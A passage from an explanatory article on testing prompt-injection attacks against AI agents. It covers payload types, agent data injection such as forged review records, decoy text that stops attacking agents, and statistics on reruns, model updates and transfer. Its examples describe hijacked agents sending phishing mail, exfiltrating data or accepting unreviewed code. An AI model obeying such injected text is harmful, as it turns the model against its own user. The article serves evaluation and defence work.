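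The small models were also worse at summarising. They scored 0.29, 0.33 and 0.43 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with a reference summary, in the same order as their attack rates, while GPT-3.5 scored 0.88. Suri and McCrae conclude that models which follow instructions better also follow malicious ones better. With four models this is only suggestive, and the GPT-3.5 score is hard to interpret because GPT-3.5 also wrote the reference summaries. The three small models alone still show the problem for a tester, because the one that was hardest to hijack was also the worst at summarising.

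### A two-by-two test

A tester can separate several of these explanations by varying whether the goal is harmful and whether the instruction comes from the user or is injected by an attacker. The harmless and harmful goals should require the same work. In the inbox, the harmless goal might be to send every contact a note with the owner's new phone number, and the harmful goal might be to send every contact a phishing message. If the tester supplies the wording of both messages, the assistant has to make the same tool calls for either goal.

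A request is "harmful" here if the model's makers want the model to refuse it no matter who asks. Sending money to a new account is not harmful in this sense, because users routinely do it, although it does great damage when an attacker chooses the account. Many of the goals in prompt-injection tests are likewise objectionable only because of who is asking, so training against harmful requests gives little protection against them.

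The figures in the next table are invented. Each is the share of attempts in which the assistant sends the messages.

| Invented model | Harmless, from user | Harmless, injected | Harmful, from user | Harmful, injected | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 90% | 4% | 4% | Refuses harmful goals but obeys outsiders |
| B | 96% | 5% | 93% | 5% | Disregards outsiders but does not refuse harmful goals |
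| C | 96% | 5% | 4% | 0% | Disregards outsiders and refuses harmful goals |
| D | 5% | 4% | 5% | 4% | Cannot do the task |
| E | 96% | 90% | 4% | 40% | Refuses harmful goals from users but much less often from outsiders |

Models A to D differ in how vulnerable they are, but somebody who injected only the phishing request would measure a success rate of 5% or less on each and might call all four resistant. An outsider can get model A to do almost anything that isn't harmful in itself. Model B is much safer when reading strangers' emails, but it will help its own user with phishing. Model D will become vulnerable as soon as its makers improve it, unless they also train it to resist injections.

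Model E is easier to recognise with a little arithmetic. If refusing harmful goals and disregarding outsiders were independent, the rate for a harmful injected goal would be roughly

(harmless injected × harmful from user) / harmless from user.

For model C this gives 5% × 4% / 96%, or about 0.2%, close to the measured rate of zero. For model E it gives 90% × 4% / 96%, or about 3.8%, but the measured rate is 40%. The difference suggests the refusal training works on requests from the user but often fails on text that a tool returns.

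Instruction-priority training should produce Model B's pattern, but so would a guard that deletes suspicious emails, an agent that never opens the newsletter, or a framing in the wrong format. To tell these apart, the tester needs a record of what the model received, a run without the guard, and more than one framing. The framing can also reveal the attack. If an injected request to send the phone number works when worded as an ordinary note but fails when worded as an emergency order, the model is reacting to the wording as well as to the source. The tester also needs to make many attempts for each cell.

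### One model's results by payload type

Watson and colleagues planted instructions in industrial paperwork and varied what the payload asked for, though they did not run the full two-by-two test. The average for their Claude Sonnet model was 10.7%, but results differed greatly from one request to another.

| Payload type | What it asks for | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Replace part of the original instructions | 0% | 30% |
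| Schema break | Use a different output format | 1% | 46% |
| Exfiltration | Reveal information that should stay out | 2% | 40% |
| Suppression | Leave out required information | 5% | about 63%, implied by the average |
| Falsification | Replace a true fact with a false one | 45% | 100% |

If each type of payload was tested equally often, falsification accounted for about 85% of successful attacks on Claude. A tester who used only override payloads would have reported that the model was immune, while one who used only falsification would have found that nearly half of the attacks succeeded.

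Watson and colleagues suggest that falsification works because it resembles normal use. The payload presents a piece of information as wrong and in need of correction, as users often do. An override payload openly contradicts the task, which makes it easier to recognise. This explanation fits the rest of the evidence, but the payload types differ in both goal and framing, so the study can't show which mattered. A test would need to request the same false price twice, once worded as an override and once as a correction. The 45% may also include some warnings that repeated the planted text.

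Some payloads failed because of the application's instructions rather than the model's training. The researchers think schema-break payloads did relatively badly in some tasks because the developer's required format explicitly ruled out extra fields, which contradicted the payload. The same payload might do better against the same model if another developer used a looser format.

Watson and colleagues compared payloads in source documents with payloads at the end of the prompt, which is close to comparing injected instructions with instructions from the user. Across all five models, moving the payload to the end of the prompt raised the success rate of overrides from 37% to 58%, exfiltration from 58% to 72% and schema breaks from 61% to 71%. These increases may not reflect how the models treat different sources, since Watson and colleagues suggest they could arise because the model reads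 the end of the prompt last. They also supplied the documents to the prompt as text files, so the models may have received everything as one message from the user. In that case, training that ranks messages by their sender could not have helped, because the payload and the user's instructions had the same sender.

### Attacks that change facts without giving orders

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that, unlike falsification payloads, don't have to tell the model what to do. An agent relies on small facts that its tools supply, such as who sent an email, which button on a web page is which, and what an earlier check found. In agent data injection, the attacker writes text that the model mistakes for one of these facts. The agent then does what its user asked, but relies on false information.

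A newsletter in the inbox might contain text that the assistant reads as a separate email from the owner's manager. If the owner has asked the assistant to deal with the manager's requests, it will include the forged one. In one of the researchers' demonstrations, a user asked a coding agent to review a proposed software change and accept it if it was safe. The change's description contained what looked like the record of a completed review. The agent read this record as its own earlier work and moved to accept the change without looking at the code.

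Choi and colleagues express the difference formally. Let I be the instructions, T the data that the agent can trust, U the data that outsiders can write and A the attacker's text. In both kinds of attack, A arrives as part of U. An ordinary injected instruction succeeds if the model behaves as though A belonged to I:

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U).

Agent data injection succeeds if the model behaves as though A belonged to T:

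M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U).

Here M is the model's output, and the plus sign means that one text contains the other. Instruction-priority training teaches the model to keep U out of I but not out of T, because U and T are both data that arrive from tools. Refusal training doesn't help, since the only request the model is following comes from its user and is acceptable. This attack could succeed even against model C in the invented table, which ignores instructions from outsiders and refuses harmful goals.

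The researchers first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without added defences, using simple questions such as who wrote the first comment in a list. The models gave the attacker's answer in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases when the data was in JSON, a common format for tool results, and in 33.3% to 100% when it described a web page. The researchers then added 108 agent data injection attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Against the strongest agent defences, ordinary injected instructions succeeded in 0.0% to 0.7% of cases, while agent data injection succeeded in up to 50%. Testing only with injected instructions would therefore have made those defences look almost completely effective.

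Some of these attacks don't count as prompt injection if the definition requires replacing or adding to the user's instructions. Choi and colleagues class them as indirect prompt injection because the attacker has the same access and can do the same damage. *SPA* (2026) gives an even simpler case, in which an agent follows exactly the steps its user intended but sends the money to an account number the attacker supplied.

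According to The Hacker News, adding short, unguessable random tags to the names of data fields reduced the technique's success rate from about 49% to 29%. Tracking where every piece of data came from stopped the attacks completely, but the agents then finished only about a third of their ordinary tasks. The Hacker News also said there was no public report of anyone using the technique outside research. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports.

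### "The model refused, so it resists injection"

People often treat a refusal as evidence that a model resists prompt injection. That inference needs four premises:

1. The refusal came from the model and not from a guard.
2. The model refused because the instruction came from somebody other than its user.
3. The model would treat other injected goals the same way, including ones that look harmless.
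4. The refusal prevented what the attacker wanted.

When the hypothetical model A declines to send the phishing message, it satisfies the first and fourth premises but not the second or third. An experiment by the security company Tracebit shows that the fourth premise can be false, though it seems too obvious to state.

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes a way to use refusals against AI agents that break into computer systems. Tracebit sells decoys, such as fake passwords, that raise an alarm when an intruder reads them. Its researchers put a short text into a decoy, on a topic likely to make the model refuse to continue. They gave agents limited access to a simulated company cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible routes of attack. They told the agents to act as security testers and get as far as they could without destroying anything, but did not tell them about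 the decoy.

| Model and outcome | No decoy | Decoy with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8: full administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2: full administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: any attack route completed | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro: any attack route completed | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6: any attack route completed | 80% | 22% |

The planted text is a prompt injection written by a defender to make the agent stop, so the injection succeeds whenever the agent refuses. A benchmark that checked only for forbidden actions would score the same runs as perfect resistance to injection.

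The other premises also explain the stops poorly. Tracebit attributes them to the model or its provider, and in its example run the agent stopped after DeepSeek's service returned an error about risky content, which looks more like a guard than a refusal by the model. The source of the text doesn't explain the stops either, because the subject mattered a great deal. Texts about sensitive biological topics stopped Claude and Gemini, while politically sensitive topics worked best on the Chinese models. If the agents had disregarded everything in the decoy, they would have carried on.

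Opus 4.8 is also not easy to hijack in general. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes benchmark results in which attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 0.5% of single attempts, and within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time. But a model that is very hard to direct can still be easy to stop, because a refusal blocks most injected goals but achieves the goal of stopping the model.

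Tracebit's 152 runs cover five models and two conditions, or about 15 runs for each combination. If Opus 4.8 had 15 runs with the planted text, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate as high as 18%. That is far below 93%, so the effect is hardly in doubt, but "failed every time" describes a small number of runs. The comparison runs also had no decoy. A decoy with innocuous text would have shown how much of the effect came from the words, although an ordinary fake password seems unlikely to stop an agent so reliably. Tracebit has an interest in the result because it now offers the technique in its product. It hadn't yet tested models with their refusal training removed. If refusals cause the stops, the text should affect those models much less.

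Attackers may also want the model to refuse. Tracebit took this idea partly from reports of malware containing text that makes AI analysis tools refuse to examine it. In the inbox, a newsletter could contain text that makes the assistant refuse to summarise any of the morning's emails. The owner's data would be safe, but the owner would lose the use of the assistant. AgentDojo's attack success rate would count this as a success only if stopping the assistant was one of the attacker's goals, but the refusal would lower its separate measure of how many user tasks the agent completes under attack.

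### Whether refusals learned in chat carry over to agents

Most refusal training began with chatbots, where a user asks for something harmful and the model declines in its next message. An agent encounters harmful text in other places, often in a tool result after hours of work. Tracebit found that texts that triggered a refusal in a single short prompt mostly failed to do so when an agent came across them during an attack. The researchers had to discard most of their candidate texts, and the table above shows results only for those they kept.

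Tracebit's explanation is that the agent has usually read tens of thousands of tokens by then, so the planted text is a tiny part of its input. This is plausible, but the text also comes from a tool in the attack, whereas in the short prompt it is most of the user's message. A model that has learned to disregard text from tools should be less likely to refuse because of such text. The observation could therefore mean that refusal training carries over badly or that instruction-priority training carries over well. Testing the same text in a long user message and in an equally long tool result would help to separate the two explanations.

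There is better evidence on instruction-priority training, some of it from 2024. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore injections in web pages, and it also became better at resisting injections from other tools, though it had seen no examples from them in training. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which were also left out of the training, rose by more than 30%. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now very old and the tests were short, so this is mainly of historical interest, but it was an early sign that a model can apply the ranking of sources to situations it hasn't seen in training.

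Guo and colleagues found the same with a much newer model. Their training tasks were simple exercises about what a response may contain, yet the trained model resisted all the attacks in OpenAI's internal set, which included attempts to make an agent send malicious emails. On another prompt-injection benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, the score rose only from 88% to 91%. When they put a safety policy in the system message, training on the ranking of sources also reduced unsafe responses from 6.6% to 0.7%. They think this is because a harmful request from the user then conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, so a model that respects the ranking has a second reason to refuse.

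How well the training carries over to a new tool can also depend on the attack. Shi and colleagues included the email tool in Gemini's training against injections but left out the calendar tool. When an automated attack developed payloads for each model, its success rate through email fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5, but through the calendar it fell only from 100% to 94.6%. A different automated attack adds strings of random tokens to the payload. Its success rate fell from 98.6% to zero through the calendar and from 74.8% to 4.2% through email. Testing only this second attack would have suggested that the protection carried over completely to the calendar.

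## Whether a payload works twice on the same model

A payload may fail by chance, which a tester can check by repeating the attempt many times. In a rerun, the tester sends an unchanged payload to the model on which it first worked. Suppose the newsletter came first in Monday's summary but fourth in Tuesday's rerun. Either the same system gives different answers to the same input, or the tester was unknowingly using a different system on Tuesday.

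The scoring may also have changed. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, judged the same outputs a second time and found that the measured success of the attacks depended on how they described the forbidden behaviour to the judge. In a rerun, testers can hold fixed only the parts of the set-up they know about and control.

### Choosing the next word at random

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, which is called sampling. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

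Pr(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T, the temperature, is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores.

For example, suppose only two words could start the inbox assistant's summary. One, with a score of 2.4, begins the newsletter's entry, and the other, with a score of 2.0, begins an entry about a deadline. The newsletter comes first 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 69% of the time at 0.5. At zero, it comes first every time because the software always picks the word with the highest score. If the two scores were swapped, the newsletter would come first 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and never at zero.

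Testers often set the temperature to zero to make their results easier to repeat. They then get a yes or no for one exact input instead of a success rate, which can mislead if the real product runs at a higher temperature. For example, a payload that works every time at zero may fail 40% of the time for actual users.

The test environment can also add randomness. In some of the Arena's tool-calling scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues had a language model make up the tool results while the agent worked. The scores from the model that judged concealment could vary too. If it gave the agent's response a passing 8 the first time and a failing 7 the second, the attack would go from a success to a failure even if the agent did the same thing both times.

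### Different answers at temperature zero

A model often gives different outputs for the same input, even when it doesn't choose tokens at random. The AI company Thinking Machines explained why in a September 2025 technical post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

Computers store floating-point numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a program that calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but one that calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gets 0.1. A model's token scores come from a huge number of sums, so adding the terms in a different order can change the scores slightly.

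Thinking Machines argues that the order of addition changes because the batch changes. A server processes requests from several users together, and the software splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, which the user can't see or control. Many engineers assumed that the order changes because graphics chips do many calculations at once and add the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines argues that this is almost never the cause when a language model is answering requests, because the standard software adds the terms in the same order every time it receives exactly the same batch.

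The differences usually don't matter, because they change the output only when two tokens have almost the same score. Once they do, the model continues from a different text. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, for an account of the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

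The researchers then changed the software to add the terms in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change made the model slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

The experiment counted different texts, but the 80 accounts of Feynman's life may not differ in ways that matter to an attacker. Rounding is unlikely to reverse a payload's result if the model strongly favours one action. If two actions are nearly tied, a payload could work when the server is quiet and fail when it is busy. This is more likely to happen in long agent tasks, because one early change of wording can affect which email the agent opens next.

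### What 25 tries add

CAISI used AgentDojo to test how much repeating an attack matters against an agent that ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It chose five injection tasks. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. The average success rate across the tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

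If every task had a 57% chance of success on each independent try, an attack would fail 25 times in a row less than once in a billion times, and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k would give an average of practically 100%. The actual increase of 23 points was large but left the average well below that, so the tasks must have had very different chances. The rates for individual tasks in this table are invented, but the second and third patterns both reproduce CAISI's averages.

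| Invented pattern | Chance per try for the five tasks | Average, one try | Average, 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks alike | 57%, 57%, 57%, 57%, 57% | 57% | almost 100% |
| One impossible task | 71%, 71%, 71%, 71%, 0% | 57% | 80% |
| A wide spread | 95%, 90%, 85%, 15%, 0% | 57% | 80% |

If the tries at each task were independent and equally likely to succeed, an average of 80% after 25 tries means that at least one of CAISI's tasks had a chance of about 6% or less per try. CAISI reports that some tasks succeeded well over 57% of the time and others far less often, which fits the third pattern better than the second. In that case, most of the variation is between tasks, and luck on a particular try matters less. The user's request may also explain some of the differences, since AgentDojo pairs each injection task with many requests.

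Putting an average p into the formula causes the same problem. If p varies from case to case, the average of (1 − p)^k is at least (1 − average p)^k, so the formula overestimates the chance of success. The error grows with the spread of p across cases.

An attack on the fourth task in the third pattern has only a 15% chance of success per try, so one that works once will probably fail when rerun. But an attacker who can try 25 times has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so a failed rerun is very weak evidence about the danger from that attacker.

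### When every rerun fails

Suppose a tester reruns the newsletter payload n times and it never works. The true chance may still be above zero. To find the highest value of p that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence, the tester sets the probability of n failures in a row to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests. No successes in 520 tries gives an upper bound of 0.57%, and none in 2,100 gives 0.14%. The approximation is a little high for small samples. For 15 runs it gives 20%, and the exact formula gives the 18% mentioned earlier for Tracebit's decoy experiment.

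The same equation gives the number of failures needed to cast doubt on a published rate. A payload that works 60% of the time would fail four times in a row only 2.6% of the time, so four straight failures are a good reason to suspect that something has changed. For a payload that works 10% of the time, it would take 29 straight failures for the probability of such a run to fall below 5%, and for one that works 1% of the time, it would take 299. A tester who reports that a payload "no longer works" after five failures may be right if the published rate was 60%, but five failures are almost no evidence against a rate of 10% or 1%.

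All of this assumes that the tries are independent. They are not if the tester sends one fixed input to a system like the modified Qwen server, which always gives the same answer. Three hundred failures there are no more informative than one. They show that this exact input fails, but the payload might still work in an inbox with a different eighth email.

Dependence is often less obvious. A tester might make 500 tries by running the payload 20 times in each of 25 inboxes. Tries in the same inbox tend to come out the same way, so they are worth fewer than 500 independent ones. A standard correction divides the number of tries by

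1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tries in each group and ρ is the correlation between tries within a group. With m = 20 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 500 tries are worth about 172, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to about 1.7%. If the tries in each inbox always agreed, they would be worth 25, and the bound would be about 11%. Kaur warns that using the reduced number in this way is only a rough guide and recommends a model in which the chance of success itself varies between groups.

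Kaur takes an example of such grouping from Anthropic's published description of Claude 2. The company's testers collected five responses to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts produced a response that the testers judged more harmful than a standard refusal, and one of those four did so in about half of its responses. Counting all 1,640 responses as independent would hide that the failures were concentrated in a few prompts.

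Tries also depend on each other if earlier ones affect the results of later ones. An agent with a memory may become more likely to reject a newsletter's instructions after seeing it several times, or a vendor may block the tester's account after the third try. After a block, another 97 failures would provide no evidence about the model. When an attacker revises the payload after every failure, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, regardless of the number of messages. A second trial requires someone to start over with no knowledge of the first.

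### Lucky payloads

A rerun can also fail because of how people choose which payloads to publish. They try many and write about the ones that worked. A payload that worked only once may have succeeded by chance.

Suppose researchers write 1,000 payloads and try each once. Ten are strong and have an 80% chance of working, and the other 990 are weak and have a 1% chance. The researchers can't tell which are which, so they publish every payload that worked, and another laboratory reruns those.

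| Kind of payload | Number | Chance per try | Expected to work the first time | Expected to work again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 990 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Strong | 10 | 80% | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| All | 1,000 | | 17.9 | 6.5 |

About 18 payloads succeed the first time, and about 36% of those succeed again. Another laboratory testing the same model would find that nearly two thirds of the published attacks fail, even though everyone reported their results honestly. More than half of the published payloads are weak because so many of the original payloads were weak.

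In general, the chance that a payload works again after working once is

E[p²] / E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p],

where E is the average over all the payloads the researchers tried and Var is the variance. If every payload has the same chance, the variance is zero, and a first success doesn't make a second one any more likely. If some payloads always work and the rest never do, every successful payload works again.

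The researchers could have avoided most of the reproducibility problems by testing each successful payload a second time before publishing. About 79% of payloads that work twice would work a third time. The researchers should exclude the first success when estimating the success rate, because they selected the payload based on it.

Selecting payloads that succeeded also selects for the judge's mistakes. If none of the 1,000 payloads worked but the judge wrongly counted 1% of failures as successes, the researchers would still have about ten attacks to publish. A rerun scored by the same judge would expose most of these false successes, but checking the ten original responses by hand would be quicker. A success that survives that check remains useful even if the payload never works again because, as Kaur argues, it shows that the model is capable of the behaviour, which no number of failures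 can disprove.

Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the Arena, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and reran each one, including on the model where it first succeeded. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. Several models that were much easier to attack in the first place had similar repeat rates.

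Only 0.5% of all attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 0.5% of the reruns would have succeeded too. A rerun success rate of 50% or more is therefore strong evidence that the successful payloads were better than the rest. It also means that up to half of the attacks that had passed the judges and won credit in the competition failed when rerun with the same conversation and target action.

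The organisers ran each attack only once per model and warn that this can give unreliable results. Only 44 attacks had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so a rerun success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. A single rerun also can't show whether each payload works half the time or half of them always work.

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks. The rebuilt versions' success rates averaged only 0.26 points above the published ones, but individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points, and only versions that scored far below the published rate got an extra round of repairs.

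### When the model changes but its name does not

The two attempts discussed so far used an unchanged model, but vendors often change their models. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) note in *Chasing Shadows* that vendors update models to make them more reliable or harder to attack, and may keep the same name. A general name such as "GPT-4o" can refer to one snapshot in May and another in August. A dated name refers to a single snapshot, but many papers give only the general name.

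The researchers measured how much this matters with a game in which the system message contains a secret key and tells the model not to reveal it. An attack succeeds if the key appears in the model's answer. They made about 1,000 attempts on each snapshot, split evenly among 16 kinds of attack, and varied the wording of the system message.

| OpenAI model | Success rate for each snapshot, oldest first |
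|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63%, 16.11% |
| GPT-4 | 9.56%, 8.05% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81%, 2.13%, 2.31% |
| GPT-4o | 1.01%, 0.10%, 0.20% |

The attacks succeeded more than three times as often on the later snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo as on the earlier one, though the opposite would have been less surprising. With this many attempts, chance can't plausibly explain such a gap. A payload that stops working after one update could therefore start working again after another.

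Evertz and colleagues describe the differences for the other models as smaller but still notable. That seems too strong for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, whose differences are about what chance would produce in 1,000 attempts. For GPT-4o, the drop from about ten successes to one is probably real, but the later difference between one success and two is not evidence of a change. These models are all old now, so the rates themselves are of little use, but the GPT-3.5 result still shows that two snapshots sold under one name can differ by more than the improvements many papers claim.

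An update to the judge can have the same effect as an update to the target. In another experiment, Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published system that uses GPT-4 to detect hateful posts. One snapshot recognised 82% of them and a later one 41%, apparently because the later one used a stricter definition of hate. If the judge in a prompt-injection test changed in this way, the measured success rate would fall by about half even though the agent behaved as before.

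Open models can change under the same name too. Microsoft released a major update to Phi-3 Mini, a small open model, without renaming it. But it published the results for both versions, and testers can download the old files from the version history on the site that hosts the model.

A tester can check for a silent update by keeping a set of old payloads, say, 20, with carefully measured success rates, and rerunning them all whenever a new result fails to repeat. If only the newsletter payload does worse, bad luck or a lucky first result is a likely explanation. If the success rates of half the 20 have changed a lot since last week, the vendor has probably changed the model, a guard or something else in the service.

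### Compressed copies and prompt formats

A tester can keep an open model's files, but people seldom run them exactly as released. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and developers usually store each one in 16 bits. Quantisation rounds the weights to fit in fewer bits. At four bits, a model with seven billion weights shrinks from about 14 gigabytes to less than five and can run on an ordinary laptop. But four bits can distinguish only 16 values, and two bits only four, so the compressed model is not quite the same as the original.

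Evertz and colleagues played the secret-key game with three open models from Meta at several levels of quantisation. They got the models from Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, and TheBloke, an account that publishes compressed copies of open models.

| Model and source | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit | 5-bit | 6-bit | 8-bit | Not quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 41.0% | 15.5% | 18.6% | 15.7% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
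| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 70.4% | 58.2% | 62.2% | 61.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 8.1% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 6.6% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 17.4% | 29.6% | 25.5% | 7.2% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 22.6% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 11.4% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

The researchers conclude that models compressed to two or three bits appear more vulnerable. This fits CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, but Llama 2 from Ollama was hardest to attack at two bits. Compression may have damaged that model so badly that it could no longer repeat the key correctly, in which case the low attack success rate reflects the damage rather than resistance to attack. Testing whether the two-bit model can repeat the key when its instructions allow it to would settle this.

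Loss of precision can't fully explain the results for the other models either. Eight-bit weights are very close to the originals, so the eight-bit and unquantised versions should behave almost identically. But attacks on Llama 3.1 succeeded twice as often on the unquantised version. For CodeLlama, the unquantised versions from the two sources gave nearly the same result, 18.2% and 19.4%, while the eight-bit versions gave 14.3% and 63.3%.

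That last gap is too large for chance, even if it rests on fewer than the 1,000 attempts the researchers report for each configuration, as it may. All seven rates in TheBloke's CodeLlama row are whole multiples of 1/98, which suggests that only about 98 attempts counted there. Even so, the two copies must differ in something other than the number of bits.

The prompt format could plausibly explain the difference between the two CodeLlama copies. Some serving programs add the markers that separate the system message from the user's message, while others require the tester to add them. If the markers are missing or belong to another model, the target may not treat the instruction to protect the key as a system message, and an attack that should fail may succeed. The mistake can also make a model look safer than it is by weakening payloads that rely on forged markers. Evertz and colleagues list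 the wrong format as a common fault in security research, but they did not test whether it caused this difference.

To find the cause of the gap in success rates, a tester could record the exact tokens one program sends to its copy of the model and feed them to the other copy. If the success rates then match, the programs were formatting the prompt differently. If the gap remains, the cause is the compressed weights or the settings that control how the program samples each token.

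## Whether a payload that works on one model works on another

A payload transfers if it works, unchanged, on a model other than the one it was written for. To test whether the newsletter payload transfers, a tester sends the second model the same text in the same inbox and scores the result by the same criterion. Even a small change to the text, such as replacing a forged marker with one that the second model uses, makes it a test of a different payload.

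### Three claims about other models

A statement like "this attack works on all the major models" can mean three things:

1. One payload works on many models. The same newsletter hijacks ten different assistants.
2. One type of framing works on many models. Posing as the inbox's owner works on all ten, but the writer has to reword the note for each.
3. Many models are vulnerable to something. Each of the ten obeys some payload, but the ten payloads may have nothing in common.

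The first claim requires a single payload that is likely to succeed on many models. The third requires only that each model has some payload likely to succeed on it, and that payload can differ from model to model. Participants in the Arena broke all 13 models, which supports the third claim but doesn't settle the other two.

Which claim matters depends on what the attacker knows. The newsletter's writer can't see which assistants the subscribers use. If a share wₘ of them use model m, the payload hijacks on average

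Σₘ wₘ × s(x, m)

of the inboxes, so the writer wants a payload that transfers. An attacker who knows that a company uses one particular model only needs a payload for that model.

### The Arena's attacks on 15 models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed their pool of 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. They added two models that had not taken part, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 that answers without reasoning first. They ran only 2,449 of the attacks on four models that can't process images.

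| Model under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier (Amazon) | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | 35% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

Most of these rates are far above the competition's 3.2% per attempt because every attack in the pool had already worked at least once on some model. The rates also depend on which models the attacks came from, and more came from the models that participants broke more often. Seven models, none of them a Claude or GPT model, account for 1,888 of the attacks (70%). Claude Opus 4.5 accounts for 44 (1.6%).

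For the competition models, each rate includes attacks rerun on the model they originally broke. This matters most for Opus 4.5, whose 2.5% rate represents about 67 successes. At least 22 of these came from its own 44 attacks, and about 18 or more came from the 150 attacks taken from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which succeeded at least 12% of the time. Together, these two groups made up 7% of the pool but produced about 60% of the successes against Opus. The same experiment can also be correctly summarized by a rate of at most 1.7%, if the reruns are excluded, or at least 5%, if each of the 13 source models counts equally.

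None of the attacks were written for Gemini 3 Pro, which gave it an advantage over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that can't explain the whole gap between their attack success rates of 16% and 45%. Even if all 344 attacks written for Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on it again, the other attacks must have succeeded against it about 37% of the time. But the 16% covers only attacks made for other models, so a participant who set out to break Gemini 3 Pro might do much better.

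The organisers also broke the results down by the model that each attack came from.

| Attacks taken from | Number | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (reruns) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | at least 12% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

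The attacks that worked on Opus also worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, while those that worked on Qwen did not work on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same pattern, but CAISI contributed to the analysis, so this is not independent confirmation.

### Why attacks on the strongest model transfer best

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weaker models rely on simpler tricks. This may be right, but some asymmetry in transfer would appear even if every attack exploited the same weakness.

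Suppose testers try one pool of payloads on models A and B. The share that works on both is the same whichever model comes first. The transfer rate from A to B is that share divided by the share that works on A, and the rate from B to A is that share divided by the share that works on B. So

transfer(A to B) / transfer(B to A) = Pr(works on B) / Pr(works on A).

Participants succeeded in 8.5% of their attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% on Opus 4.5. If they had tried the same payloads on both, attacks that succeeded on Opus would transfer to Gemini 17 times as often as the reverse, perhaps 68% versus 4% of the time. They wrote partly different payloads for each model, so the ratio need not be exactly 17, but we should still expect a large asymmetry between models that differ this much in robustness.

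The high transfer rates are more informative than the asymmetry. If success on Opus were unrelated to success on Gemini, attacks that succeeded on Opus would work on Gemini about as often as any other attempt, which is 8.5% of the time. They worked at least 44% of the time, so some payloads are evidently stronger than others on nearly every model. The transfer rates don't show whether those payloads exploit a deeper weakness or are only better written.

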